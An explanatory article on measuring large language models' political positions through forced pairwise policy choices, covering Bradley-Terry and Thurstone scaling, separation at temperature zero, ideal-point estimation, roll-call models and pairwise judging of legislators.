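# Measuring the political position of chatbots with forced pairwise choices and Bradley-Terry scaling

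## What a chatbot's political position could mean, and why researchers force choices

A forced pairwise choice is a question that offers two options and requires the respondent to pick one. Researchers use such questions to estimate where a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, falls on a political scale. One question might ask the model to choose between abolishing the federal death penalty and introducing a national carbon tax by replying "A" or "B". Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) included both proposals in the test material for *Utility Engineering*. They asked language models which of two states of the world they would prefer and told them to respond with a single letter.

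One such answer carries almost no political information. In the United States the left tends to favour both proposals, so a model that picks the carbon tax could still sit almost anywhere between left and right. The information lies in the pattern over many pairs. Mazeika and colleagues compiled 150 US policy proposals on healthcare, education, immigration and other areas, which makes 11,175 possible pairs. With large sets they query only a selection of the pairs, show each pair in both orders, and fit a statistical model that gives every option a number for how strongly the language model favours it. (Theirs is a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores.)

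A list of favoured proposals shows a chatbot's political position only when it is compared with other preferences. Mazeika and colleagues therefore had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, imitate the preferences of more than 30 politicians and party averages, and looked for the dimension along which all these sets of preferences differed most. Left and right separated along this dimension, and the tested models clustered together. Because the politicians' preferences were simulated, the results depend on how accurately Llama 3.3 imitated them as well as on what the tested models chose.

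Researchers want to measure chatbots' political positions because chatbots may pass political views on to their users. OpenAI and Anthropic have published bias evaluations of their own models. The US government also wants evidence when it buys language models. In December 2025, the White House budget director told agencies to address "ideological neutrality" in their contracts for these models (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). The guidance lets agencies ask vendors for bias-test results but does not prescribe a scale. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the General Services Administration has since dropped most of that wording from its own contract clause but keeps a right to run automated checks for "unsolicited ideological content". By contrast, a Pentagon memo of 20 October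 2026 treats the neutrality rules as mandatory, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

### Ideology and ideal points

Political scientists have never agreed on what "ideology" means. O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, cite a survey by the political scientist John Gerring that catalogues hundreds of definitions. Quantitative researchers mostly avoid the dispute by treating ideology as a scale and placing people on it so that their positions predict behavior such as voting.

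An ideal point is the place on that scale that a chooser likes best, and options appeal less the further they are from it. Suppose the scale is the top rate of income tax and a legislator's ideal point is 35%. The legislator would choose the lower rate when offered 40% or 60%, but the higher rate when offered 10% or 30%, because those choices are closer to 35%.

Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal built the best-known version of the idea for the US Congress. In their model, each legislator *i* has an ideal point *x<sub>i</sub>* and each bill *j* has a position *z<sub>j</sub>* in the same two-dimensional space. The further a bill is from a legislator's ideal point, the less likely the legislator is to vote yes. The researcher observes only the votes, and estimates both sets of positions by searching for the values that make those votes most likely.

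Researchers have to infer *x<sub>i</sub>* because they cannot look it up. Legislators can describe their own positions, but each will use words like "moderate" differently. A single vote may reflect a bargain, a local interest or a mistake. The pattern across many votes is more informative, and legislators who often vote together end up close together on the scale. A person, not the fitting procedure, then labels the ends "left" and "right" after seeing which legislators are there. Gerring objected that this defines a concept backwards, by measuring first and naming afterwards. The objection seems stronger for language models than for legislators, since decades of research support the labels for Congress, while nobody knows in advance whether a model's choices on healthcare and immigration are related at all.

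A language model's political position is a summary of its behaviour. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, use "LLM ideology" as shorthand for behaving as if one held an ideology, and leave open whether a model can believe anything. Mazeika and colleagues read the coherence of the choices as a sign that models have values in a meaningful sense. Scaling the choices requires only the weaker claim about behaviour. The position also depends on the conditions of the test, including the role the prompt assigns. Aldahoul and colleagues told models to pretend to be a voter, a judge or a member of Congress, whereas Mazeika and colleagues asked for the model's own preference.

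Aldahoul and colleagues also avoid the phrase "political bias". In statistics, bias is the gap between an estimate and the truth, and political neutrality has no agreed definition that could serve as the truth. A position doesn't require such a definition, because it only places one chooser relative to others. A single number can still mislead, since a chooser may land in the middle by having no opinions, moderate opinions, or extreme opinions that cancel out. Among the 31 models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested, the small overall lean was largely the net result of opposing extreme views on particular topics.

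### Three uses of pairwise comparison

Studies of language models and politics use pairwise comparison for three purposes, often with the same statistical methods, and their results are easy to mix up.

Some researchers use the model to judge the politics of others. Wu and colleagues asked questions such as "Which Senator is more liberal: Bernie Sanders or Elizabeth Warren?" (quoted in O'Hagan and Schein), fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the answers, and got a ranking of senators close to the established ones. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) applies the method to federal agencies, asking three models which of two agencies people perceive as more liberal. The resulting scores describe the senators and agencies. Because they draw on the model's knowledge of where others stand, a model of any political leaning could get them right.

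Only one of the three designs scales the model's own preferences. In this design, the model picks which of two policies it prefers. Each policy gets a score, and the pattern of scores describes the model.

People can also judge the models. Respondents read texts by different models and say which is more slanted, and in which direction. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on survey research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, describes a related design in which Americans rated models' answers to contentious questions, such as whether the country should abolish the death penalty. The model does not have to pick a side, because the score measures how readers react to the wording, emphasis and omissions in its answer.

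These quantities can differ without contradiction. A model may correctly place abolition of the death penalty on the left, choose to keep the death penalty when forced to pick, and write an answer on the subject that most readers find balanced. So a model's success at ranking senators is not evidence that a scale built from its own choices is accurate.

### Why researchers force a choice

The simplest reason to force a choice is that models often decline to answer. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Without an instruction to pick one, five of the models gave at most one usable answer each, and even the model that answered most often gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the propositions.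 The models typically said that an AI has no opinions, and many then argued both sides. Those models are long out of date, but the problem persists in newer ones. If a researcher dropped the unanswered questions, each model would in effect take a different test, made up only of the questions it answered.

Asking for a number instead creates another problem, because the numbers have no fixed meaning. When O'Hagan and Schein asked GPT-4 to place Bernie Sanders between −10 and +10, it gave a range of −6 to −8, but another model may use the numbers differently. A choice between two options needs no numbers. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites earlier evidence that scores from human annotators' pairwise comparisons are more reliable than experts' direct ratings. That evidence concerns judgments about texts, and it may not carry over to a model's preferences.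 Direct ratings can also work well, since the ones O'Hagan and Schein collected for senators correlated highly with scales built from votes and campaign donations.

Forced choices also show a model's priorities. A model asked about one proposal at a time can answer in favor of both lower taxes and better-funded hospitals, but it has to rank them when asked to choose between them.

A forced answer may create the preference it appears to report. If a model leans neither way between two tax plans, it still has to pick one, and the order of the options or a stray word may decide which. Many researchers use a deterministic setting, in which the model always returns its most probable answer, so a 51% chance of choosing one plan looks the same as a 99% chance. Sampling repeatedly and reversing the order of the options can reveal much of this. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues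 (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" in abstract comparisons of values, and every model did so in at least 48% of cases. For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers pressed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer political quizzes, and it sometimes stated that it was picking an option arbitrarily because they insisted.

Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only when forced to, that side is a poor basis for conclusions about the model. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, adds that a forced test cannot distinguish a model with liberal leanings from one whose default answers happen to match liberal positions on that set of questions. In Tam's own experiment, Llama 3.1 8B completed 84 open-ended prompts with balanced text, though this is one small model from 2024. The distinction between leanings and defaults matters less if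 "position" means only a summary of choices, since defaults that consistently fall on one side are still a fact about the model's behaviour when forced to choose. Tam's result is nevertheless a good reason not to assume that ordinary answers lean the same way.

There is also evidence that forcing a choice distorts results less than this suggests. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports that in tests of social bias, adding a neutral option rarely shifted models' preferences by more than five percentage points. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares immediate forced answers on geopolitical questions with answers given after free reasoning. Six of the seven models leaned the same way both times, and the seventh was close to neutral both times. Neither result concerns party politics. The models in the geopolitical test also still ended on "A" or "B" at least 97% of the time, so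 the test shows that the lean persists after reasoning but leaves open whether it would persist if the models were allowed not to choose.

### The model and the product

Researchers can collect thousands of one-letter answers most easily through a developer interface, which lets a program send questions straight to the model. Most people instead use a deployed chatbot, which combines the model with a system prompt (standing instructions from the company), filters that block or alter some answers, and often a web search. Any of these can change a political answer, so Vought's memo lists system prompts, filters and resellers' modifications as separate things an agency may ask about.

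The Brookings researchers tested products, and one of them shows that the added layers can have uneven effects. Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, runs on the answer engine Perplexity. It cited only a handful of conservative outlets but still scored on the left in both quizzes. A score obtained through a developer interface describes only one component of what the public uses, so researchers need to check whether the rest of the product changes that score.

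### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or equivalent measurements of the same model agree. A researcher can check it by asking the same questions again, reversing the options or rewording the prompt. Röttger and colleagues tried ten nearly identical wordings on GPT-3.5 and got contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions. The model agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when they asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view".

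A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. One check is convergent validity, the agreement between measures that use different methods but are meant to capture the same thing. Convergent validity was poor in the Brookings tests of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test, yet a Pew Research Center quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Either at least one of the quizzes measured something other than a general left-right position, or Grok had no such position.

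A measure has discriminant validity if it does not correlate strongly with measures of something else, such as a habit of answering no. Röttger and colleagues describe a test in which Hartmann and colleagues negated the Political Compass propositions and found that GPT-3.5 then looked substantially more centrist. If the model had responded only to the content, its answers would have flipped and its position would have stayed the same. Some of the apparent position therefore probably came from a habit of agreeing or disagreeing. Pairwise choices remove that habit from the measurement because there is no statement to agree with, but a model may tend to choose whichever option comes first.

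## How pairwise choices become a political scale

The Bradley-Terry model is the usual way to turn pairwise choices into numbers. Ernst Zermelo devised it in 1929 to rate the players in a tournament, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In a political test, policies, parties or candidates take the place of the players, and an option wins when the chooser picks it.

### Scoring the options

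The model gives each option *i* a score *s<sub>i</sub>* and assumes that the log-odds of choosing *i* over *j* equal the difference between their scores:

log ( P(*i* beats *j*) / P(*j* beats *i*) ) = *s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>*

Two options with equal scores each win half the time. The chooser picks the higher-scoring option about 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, about 88% when they differ by 2, and more than 99% when they differ by 5.

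Bradley-Terry scaling assumes that one number per option is enough to predict the choice between any two options. Suppose a language model prefers a carbon tax to abolishing the death penalty with odds of 3 to 1, and abolishing the death penalty to a border wall with odds of 2 to 1. It should then prefer the carbon tax to the wall with odds of 6 to 1. Real choices follow this rule only approximately. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers. It found that votes between versions of the same chatbot were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted.

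Researchers usually estimate the scores by maximum likelihood. For any set of scores, the formula gives the probability of each choice the chooser made. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities, and researchers look for the scores that maximize it. If a language model picks the carbon tax over the wall in three of four tries, and *p* is its probability of doing so, the likelihood is proportional to *p*³(1 − *p*). This is largest at *p* = 0.75, so the estimated gap between the two scores is log 3, or about 1.1.

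With many options, no direct formula gives the best-fitting scores, but the likelihood has only one peak, and a computer can find it by repeated small improvements. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) presents a procedure that finds it over a hundred times faster than Zermelo's in some cases. At the peak, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. So if the researcher asks about every pair equally often, the scores put the options in the same order as a simple count of wins. The Bradley-Terry model also estimates the distances between options, and it still works when the researcher has asked about only some of the pairs.

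The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the result, and the researcher has to choose a zero point. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to a software package for fitting these models, sets one option to zero. Its example ranks four statistics journals by how often they cite one another. When *Biometrika* is set to zero, a second journal scores 0.27. When a third journal is set to zero instead, *Biometrika* scores 0.48 and the second journal 0.75, so the difference between them is still 0.27. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) instead makes the scores add up to zero.

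Neither convention makes zero the political centre, and a positive score doesn't mean that the chooser approves of an option. A language model that would reject all 150 proposals in Mazeika and colleagues' test could get the same scores as one that would accept them all.

The comparisons also have to link all the items, directly or indirectly. If researchers compare healthcare proposals only with each other, and immigration proposals only with each other, they can't place both groups on one scale. Comparing a small share of the possible pairs can be enough to link the items. One data set in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* contains 3,499 statements from congressional hearings. Annotators compared only about 0.6% of the possible pairs, but splitting the data into separate groups would still require removing 17 statements.

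Finite scores require a stronger condition, which *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) credits to Lester Ford. For every way of dividing the options into two groups, each group must contain an option that has beaten an option in the other, so the condition fails if even one option never loses.

Ties usually count as half a win for each option. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) did this in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* when ChatGPT did not pick either of two senators as more liberal. The R guide calls the method "crude but simple". In the guide's examples, once the scores are rescaled, it gives nearly the same results as more elaborate models that estimate how often evenly matched options tie.

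A forced choice doesn't allow ties, but counterbalancing, which shows each pair in both orders, can produce the equivalent of one. If a language model always picks the first option, each option gets one win. Researchers can also add a term to the Bradley-Terry model for the advantage of coming first. Counting refusals as ties is riskier. A language model may refuse to choose between two proposals because of how its developer trained it, but still strongly favor one when pressed.

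### Deterministic answers and infinite scores

Temperature controls how much randomness enters a language model's answers. Many researchers set it to zero, which makes the answers deterministic but causes problems for maximum likelihood estimation.

Suppose a language model picks the carbon tax over the wall in all ten tries. The probability of ten such answers is 0.28 if the gap between the two policies' scores is 2, 0.94 if it is 5, and more than 0.999 if it is 10. A larger gap always fits these answers better, so the estimate has no finite value, a problem statisticians call separation.

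Separation can affect a single option that always wins or always loses, but with a language model at temperature zero it can affect every option. If the answers form a perfect ranking of 150 proposals, the plain method makes every gap in the ranking infinite, so it works worst when the choices are most consistent. If the answers instead form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, each option has one win and one loss, so all three get the same score, as if the model were indifferent.

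Software doesn't always warn of this problem. In *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, Kosmidis and Firth (2018) fitted the Bradley-Terry model to basketball results from a period when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. A standard program put the team 19.24 points below the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no warning. The estimate was still falling toward minus infinity when the program stopped. Because the standard error was so large, a routine test found no evidence that the Spurs, who had won 13 of their 17 games, were the better team.

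One solution is bias-reduced estimation, which adds a penalty that pulls the estimated probabilities towards one half. Kosmidis and Firth proved that the resulting scores are always finite. With only two options, the penalty is equivalent to giving each an extra half-win. Ten wins out of ten then count as 10.5 against 0.5, and the gap between the two scores is log 21, or about 3.0. Wu and colleagues used this method to score senators.

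The correction's confidence intervals are also finite, so they are certain to miss the true gap if it is large enough. This is a realistic problem for a language model that would never choose one of the two options.

A researcher can also use a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing any data, about which scores are plausible. In *Ranking with multiple types of pairwise comparisons* (2022), Newman argues that maximum likelihood in effect treats all scores from minus to plus infinity as equally plausible, which puts nearly all the weight on enormous values. He prefers a prior that works like giving each option one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent.

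The strength of the penalty can change the ranking when there are few comparisons. Yan gives an example with four options where options 2 and 4 are never compared with each other. Adding 0.1 of a win to both sides of every possible pair ranks option 2 above option 4, but adding 0.5 reverses their order. Yan's own method adds the extra wins only to pairs that the researcher compared, and it gave the same ranking for every amount from 0.001 to 2.

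These fixes make the scores finite, but they cannot recover information missing from the answers. At temperature zero, the language model's answers determine the order of the options, but the distances between them depend largely on the penalty and on how often the researcher asked each question.

It is better to record how strong each preference is than to record only the choice. A language model computes a probability for "A" and for "B" before it answers, and some developer interfaces let researchers see these numbers. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* records them for pairs of texts and averages them over different orders. This distinguishes a 51% preference from a 99% one. The probabilities may still be too extreme, since the same paper cites evidence that language models are often overconfident in their top answer when they give numerical ratings.

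### Repeated answers as evidence

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that every choice is independent of the others. This assumption fails when a researcher repeats a question at temperature zero, because the second answer has to match the first. The estimated gap still grows with each repeat. With the half-win correction, one win out of one gives a gap of 1.1, ten out of ten give 3.0, and a hundred out of a hundred give 5.3. The repeats add no information, so identical repeats at temperature zero should count once.

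Wu and colleagues asked ChatGPT about all 5,151 pairs of senators three times at temperature 1. Repeating the questions helps average out chance variation in the answers, but it can't show how they would change with different wording.

More repeats also cannot show whether another set of proposals would give the same result. A study with 100,000 answers about 20 proposals still has a sample of only 20 proposals. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, asked language models to make pairwise policy choices in the role of real survey respondents. Their estimates of how often the choice changed when they swapped the two proposals looked precise when they allowed only for the selection of respondents, and less precise when they also allowed for the selection of proposals.

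*Bradley-Terry Models in R* describes a partial remedy in which a random term is added for each option. The model then treats comparisons that share an option as related, which makes the margins of error more realistic.

### Thurstone's model

Mazeika and colleagues did not use the Bradley-Terry model itself but one that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published it in 1927. It assumes that the value a chooser puts on an option varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The chooser picks whichever option has the higher value at that moment, so

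P(*i* beats *j*) = Φ( (*μ<sub>i</sub>* − *μ<sub>j</sub>*) / √(*σ<sub>i</sub>*² + *σ<sub>j</sub>*²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all options have the same variance, the results are almost identical to Bradley-Terry scores apart from the units.

Mazeika and colleagues let the variance differ between options. A vague proposal can have a wide spread because the language model's rating of it changes more from one comparison to another. This requires estimating two numbers for every option instead of one, or 300 numbers for 150 proposals. Thurstone's model doesn't avoid separation either, as Yan points out, because its maximum-likelihood estimates fail under the same conditions.

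### From option scores to an ideal point

Both models score the options, not the chooser. Newman gives the example of a 2010 *Washington Post* online survey that showed readers pairs of political figures and asked which had had the worse week. The 76,632 answers give each of the 67 figures a score, but they don't give the readers a position. Likewise, a chatbot's choices between policies give scores to the policies, not to the chatbot. Averaging those scores doesn't give the chatbot a position either, because the average is zero by convention.

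A model can predict political choices well without giving anyone a political position. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia used several methods to predict choices that Chilean adults had made between policy proposals. Bradley-Terry scores for the proposals, which are the same for every person, predicted 67.9% of the choices correctly. A more complex model that also gave each person a position in a two-dimensional space predicted 66.2% correctly. So the accuracy of Bradley-Terry predictions is not evidence that the scores reveal a political position.

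To place the chooser, the researcher needs a second step and some outside information. Suppose the researcher already knows each option's position *z* on a left-right scale. Suppose also that an option's appeal falls with the square of its distance from the chooser's ideal point *x*. The score of an option at *z* is then

*s*(*z*) = −*b*(*x* − *z*)² + constant

where *b* is the rate at which appeal falls with distance. A chooser with a large *b* is decisive, and one with a small *b* often picks the option that is further away. Multiplying out the square gives

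*s*(*z*) = 2*bx* · *z* − *b* · *z*² + constant

The remaining term, −*bx*², is the same for every option, so it becomes part of the constant. The researcher can then run an ordinary regression of the scores on *z* and *z*². The coefficient on *z* estimates 2*bx*, and the coefficient on *z*² estimates −*b*. Dividing the first coefficient by minus twice the second gives *x*.

For example, if five tax plans sit at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, from left to right, and a chooser has *x* = −0.5 and *b* = 1, the plans' scores are −2.25, −0.25, −0.25, −2.25 and −6.25. A program that makes the scores add up to zero would report 0, 2, 2, 0 and −4, which is the same curve shifted up by 2.25. Regressing either set of scores on *z* and *z*² gives a coefficient of −1 for each. Dividing the coefficient on *z* by 2*b*, which is 2 here, gives the correct ideal point, −0.5.

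The Bradley-Terry model can also include *z* and *z*² directly, which accounts better for the uncertainty in the scores. The R guide does something similar with fights between lizards, using body length to predict fighting ability. A random term for each lizard accounts for the differences in ability that length does not explain, which were large in that example. Political proposals would need such a term too, because a language model may favour a proposal for reasons unrelated to left and right, such as clear wording or low cost.

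#### Finding the position from a ranking

Even deterministic answers contain some information about the ideal point. In the 1950s and 1960s the psychologist Clyde Coombs developed the unfolding model, which places choosers and options on the same line and assumes that choosers prefer the closer option. The model allows at most 11 of the 120 possible rankings of five options, according to the formula in *Ranking patterns of the unfolding model and arrangements*.

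Suppose a language model at temperature zero ranks the five tax plans in the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2. It prefers the plan at 0 to the one at −1, so its ideal point *x* must lie to the right of −0.5, the midpoint between them. It also prefers the plan at −1 to the one at 1, so *x* must lie to the left of 0. The ranking therefore puts *x* between −0.5 and 0 but gives no information about *b*. *As you like it* (2018) applies the same idea to users' tastes, using each choice between two items to narrow down the user's ideal point.

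### Position and decisiveness

A researcher might be tempted to leave out *z*² and look only at the slope of the scores from left to right. A negative slope would mean that the language model leans left, and a steeper one that it leans further left. When the option pool is balanced around zero, as in the example, this slope equals 2*bx*. It therefore mixes the chooser's position with its decisiveness, and two very different choosers can have the same slope:

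| Position of the option | Score when *x* = −0.5 and *b* = 1 | Score when *x* = −2 and *b* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2.25 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 1 | −2.25 | −2.25 |
| 2 | −6.25 | −4 |

Both choosers have a slope of −1. The chooser at −0.5 is a moderate with firm preferences, who picks the plan at −1 over the more radical plan at −2 88% of the time. The chooser at −2 likes the most radical plan, at −2, best but picks it over the plan at −1 only 56% of the time. The two choosers differ in their coefficient on *z*², which is −1 for the moderate and −0.25 for the radical.

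This matters for comparing language models because their decisiveness can change for non-political reasons. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 halves the log-odds between "A" and "B", which halves *b* and the slope but leaves *x* unchanged. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger language models were more decisive than smaller ones across 500 varied outcomes. A researcher who compared slopes could therefore conclude that a large model was further left than a small one when both had the same ideal point.

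The correlation between the scores and the options' positions is a better shortcut, because multiplying all the scores by the same number does not change it. It is −0.65 for the moderate in the table and −0.96 for the radical. But random error in the scores pulls the correlation towards zero, so a radical chooser with erratic answers could look moderate.

The full regression is also unreliable when *b* is small, because the researcher is then dividing by a number close to zero and a small error has a large effect. For the radical in the table, an error of 0.1 in the coefficient on *z*² would move the estimated ideal point from −2 to either −1.4 or −3.3. If that coefficient is positive, the chooser prefers both ends of the scale to the middle, and no ideal point exists.

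The biggest practical difficulty is probably finding each proposal's position, *z*. Tax rates have an obvious order, but it is much harder to say how far a carbon tax lies to the left of abolishing the death penalty. Experts could rate the proposals, or the researcher could estimate their positions from how politicians voted on them. Asking a language model which proposals are more left-wing would be cheaper, but if the same model then makes the choices, mistakes in its political knowledge could distort the estimate of its own position.

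### Using other choosers as a reference

When the options' political positions are unknown, researchers can instead compare the language model with other choosers. Mazeika and colleagues did this with their simulated politicians, using principal component analysis. This method gives each proposal a weight so that the weighted sums of the scores differ as much as possible between choosers. Each chooser's weighted sum is its position on the main axis.

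This method doesn't need *z*, but it does need reference choosers whose politics are already known, because the analysis doesn't identify which end of the axis is left. The axis also depends on which choosers the researcher includes. American politicians disagree mostly along party lines, so including many of them will tend to produce a party axis. Language models that agree on most political questions might differ most on something else, and the axis would then reflect that difference.

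Principal components can mix position and decisiveness, as a slope can. If appeal falls with squared distance and all choosers have the same decisiveness *b*, their scores differ only because of their positions *x*, and the main axis measures position. If *b* varies, the axis can reflect both, and the moderate and the radical in the table may end up close together. Rescaling every chooser's scores to the same overall spread removes *b*, but random error remains a problem, as it does for the correlation.

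#### Roll-call models

Roll-call models use a legislature's recorded votes to estimate the position of the chooser, in this case the legislator, directly. The best known are Poole and Rosenthal's NOMINATE and the Bayesian ideal-point model that Joshua Clinton, Simon Jackman and Douglas Rivers published in 2004. Both treat a vote as a forced choice between the bill and the outcome if it fails. Both assume that legislators vote for whichever is closer to their ideal point, with some random error.

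With squared distances, the difference in appeal between a bill at *y* and a status quo at *q*, for a legislator at *x<sub>i</sub>*, is

−*b*(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *y*)² + *b*(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *q*)² = 2*b*(*y* − *q*) · *x<sub>i</sub>* − *b*(*y*² − *q*²)

The squares of *x<sub>i</sub>* cancel, so the difference is linear in *x<sub>i</sub>*, with one slope and one intercept for each vote. The model turns this difference into a probability of voting yes. The Bayesian version estimates the slopes and intercepts together with the legislators' ideal points and puts a prior on all of them, so a legislator who always votes the same way still gets a finite position. NOMINATE replaces squared distance with a bell-shaped curve, so moving an already distant bill further away has little effect.

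The algebra is the same as in the tax example, but here the data come from hundreds of legislators voting on the same bills, and the patterns of agreement among them show which bills are politically similar. A single language model's choices contain no such patterns. If the chooser in the tax example and all five plans were 3.5 points further to the right, every score would be the same. So one language model's choices alone cannot show whether it stands on the left or the right, however many it makes.

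Even with many legislators, researchers need some outside information, because shifting, stretching or reversing the whole scale doesn't change how well it fits the votes. They therefore fix the scale in advance, for example by placing a well-known liberal at −1 and a well-known conservative at 1.

The straight line also has a drawback, because it implies that the probability of a yes vote rises or falls steadily from one end of the scale to the other. A compromise may lose votes at both ends, because one side thinks it goes too far and the other thinks it doesn't go far enough. *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (Lei and Rodriguez, 2023) presents models that allow for this. For the US House of Representatives and the Supreme Court, these models performed better than the alternatives even after a penalty for complexity, and the estimated positions were closer to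 how people perceive the legislators and justices.

Roll-call models usually assume the same amount of random error for all legislators, which brings back the problem of decisiveness. Suppose a researcher knows the positions of the five tax plans, asks about every pair equally often, and assumes that *b* = 1 for everyone. The radical chooser, whose ideal point is −2 and whose true *b* is 0.25, would then get an estimated ideal point of about −0.95. A language model's decisiveness depends on its size and temperature settings, so it would be safer to estimate *b* separately for each model.

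Researchers can apply the same approach to pairwise choices. The models in *Unfolding-Model-Based Visualization* (2020) place respondents and items as points in one space, and can estimate from the data how appeal falls with distance instead of assuming that it falls with the square of the distance. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia used a neural network to place 1,991 Chilean adults and a set of policy proposals in the same two-dimensional space, based on 20 choices per person. They then fitted a separate space for language models playing the same people. Because separately fitted spaces have no common direction or scale, they aligned the two spaces by matching the proposals.

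A researcher could measure a chatbot's own position in a similar way, by giving it pairs that many people have already answered and fixing the proposals at the positions estimated from the human choices. This only works if the proposals relate to each other in the same way for the chatbot as for people. The Chilean results give reason to doubt this, because the distances between proposals in the language models' spaces hardly correlated with those in the human space (0.02 to 0.14). Those language models were role-playing other people, so their own preferences might match the human arrangement better, but a researcher would have to check this before using human choices to fix the scale.

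## Pairwise scaling of legislators and parties

Most of the evidence that pairwise comparison can produce a sound political scale comes from studies in which people or language models judge others, such as senators or parties. Researchers can check these scales against voting records, expert surveys and politicians' descriptions of themselves, but they have no such record for a chatbot's own position.

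### People as judges

Roll-call votes are a poor guide to individual views where parties enforce discipline, because they mostly separate government from opposition. In *Measuring legislators' ideological position in large chambers using pairwise-comparisons*, Breunig and Guinaudeau therefore surveyed 24 leaders of German parties' youth wings, who often work closely with legislators. Each leader repeatedly saw two members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, and said which was more left-wing. The Bundestag's 709 members make about 251,000 possible pairs. An algorithm skipped the pairs whose outcome a leader's earlier answers already implied, and 11,453 comparisons were enough to score every member. The scores put the six parties in the accepted order and separated the known wings of the Greens and the Social Democrats.

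The judges had strong politics of their own, and Breunig and Guinaudeau treat this as a source of error. A Young Green who stands well to the left of the party might describe its legislators as further left than they are. They therefore recruited judges from all six parties, had each of them compare members of every party, and let the statistical model allow for differences between judges. They also showed only a name and a portrait, since a party label would have let a judge answer without knowing anything about the member. When several judges rated the same pair, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77. (On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.)

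The German study built on *Trump and the Shifting Meaning of "Conservative"* (2022), for which Hopkins and Noel collected 9,030 comparisons of US senators from party activists in three surveys during 2016. The Bradley-Terry scores correlated with NOMINATE, but activists sometimes saw senators with very conservative voting records as less conservative if they did not support Donald Trump. Hopkins and Noel wrote in an article for YouGov that Jeff Flake and Ben Sasse had voted about as conservatively as Ted Cruz, yet activists placed them much nearer the centre. In a 2021 follow-up survey, activists rated Trump as more conservative than all but 10 of 114 politicians, although he had campaigned in 2016 on protecting Social Security and Medicare.

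Noel told APSR's *Conversations with Authors* that activists who were cool towards Trump saw the same pattern as his supporters, so the judges' loyalties seem to have had little effect on this result. It is less clear what the judges meant by "conservative". *Has Donald Trump changed the perceived meaning of "conservative"?*, a conference paper from April 2026, found that Trump influences which legislators and policies people see as conservative, but it found mixed evidence on whether people's definitions of the word have changed.

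This method measures reputation, which can differ from voting. Senator Patrick Toomey, who had voted to convict Trump in the second impeachment trial, was scored as a fairly liberal Republican. He publicly objected, citing his conservative record. DW-NOMINATE, the current version of the roll-call scale, also shows a conservative record. Neither result is wrong, since DW-NOMINATE measures votes rather than reputation.

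In 2016 the activists declined to rate 40% of the pairs because they did not know one or both senators. The less familiar senators tended to get centrist scores, probably because people who only half know a senator answer partly at random, which pulls the score towards the middle. A language model that is forced to choose can't skip a pair, so its scores for obscure politicians may have the same problem.

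The same technique works on texts. In *A Pairwise Comparison Framework for Fast, Flexible, and Reliable Human Coding*, Carlson and Montgomery (2017) paid online workers to compare political documents, and validated the results on advertisements for Senate candidates and State Department reports on human rights. Unlike someone rating documents one at a time, a worker comparing two doesn't have to remember earlier ratings to keep to the same standard. According to *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, the workers' scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with experts' direct ratings of how negative the advertisements were, and 0.77 with experts' direct ratings of the fear expressed in a set of survey answers about immigration.

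### ChatGPT as a judge of senators

Wu and colleagues replaced the activists with ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. They gave it the names, parties and states of two senators from the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021) and asked which was more liberal, based on voting records and statements. When both senators were Republicans, they asked which was more conservative, because ChatGPT otherwise often replied that neither was liberal. ChatGPT usually answered with a short paragraph, so they used a second prompt to extract the name it had picked.

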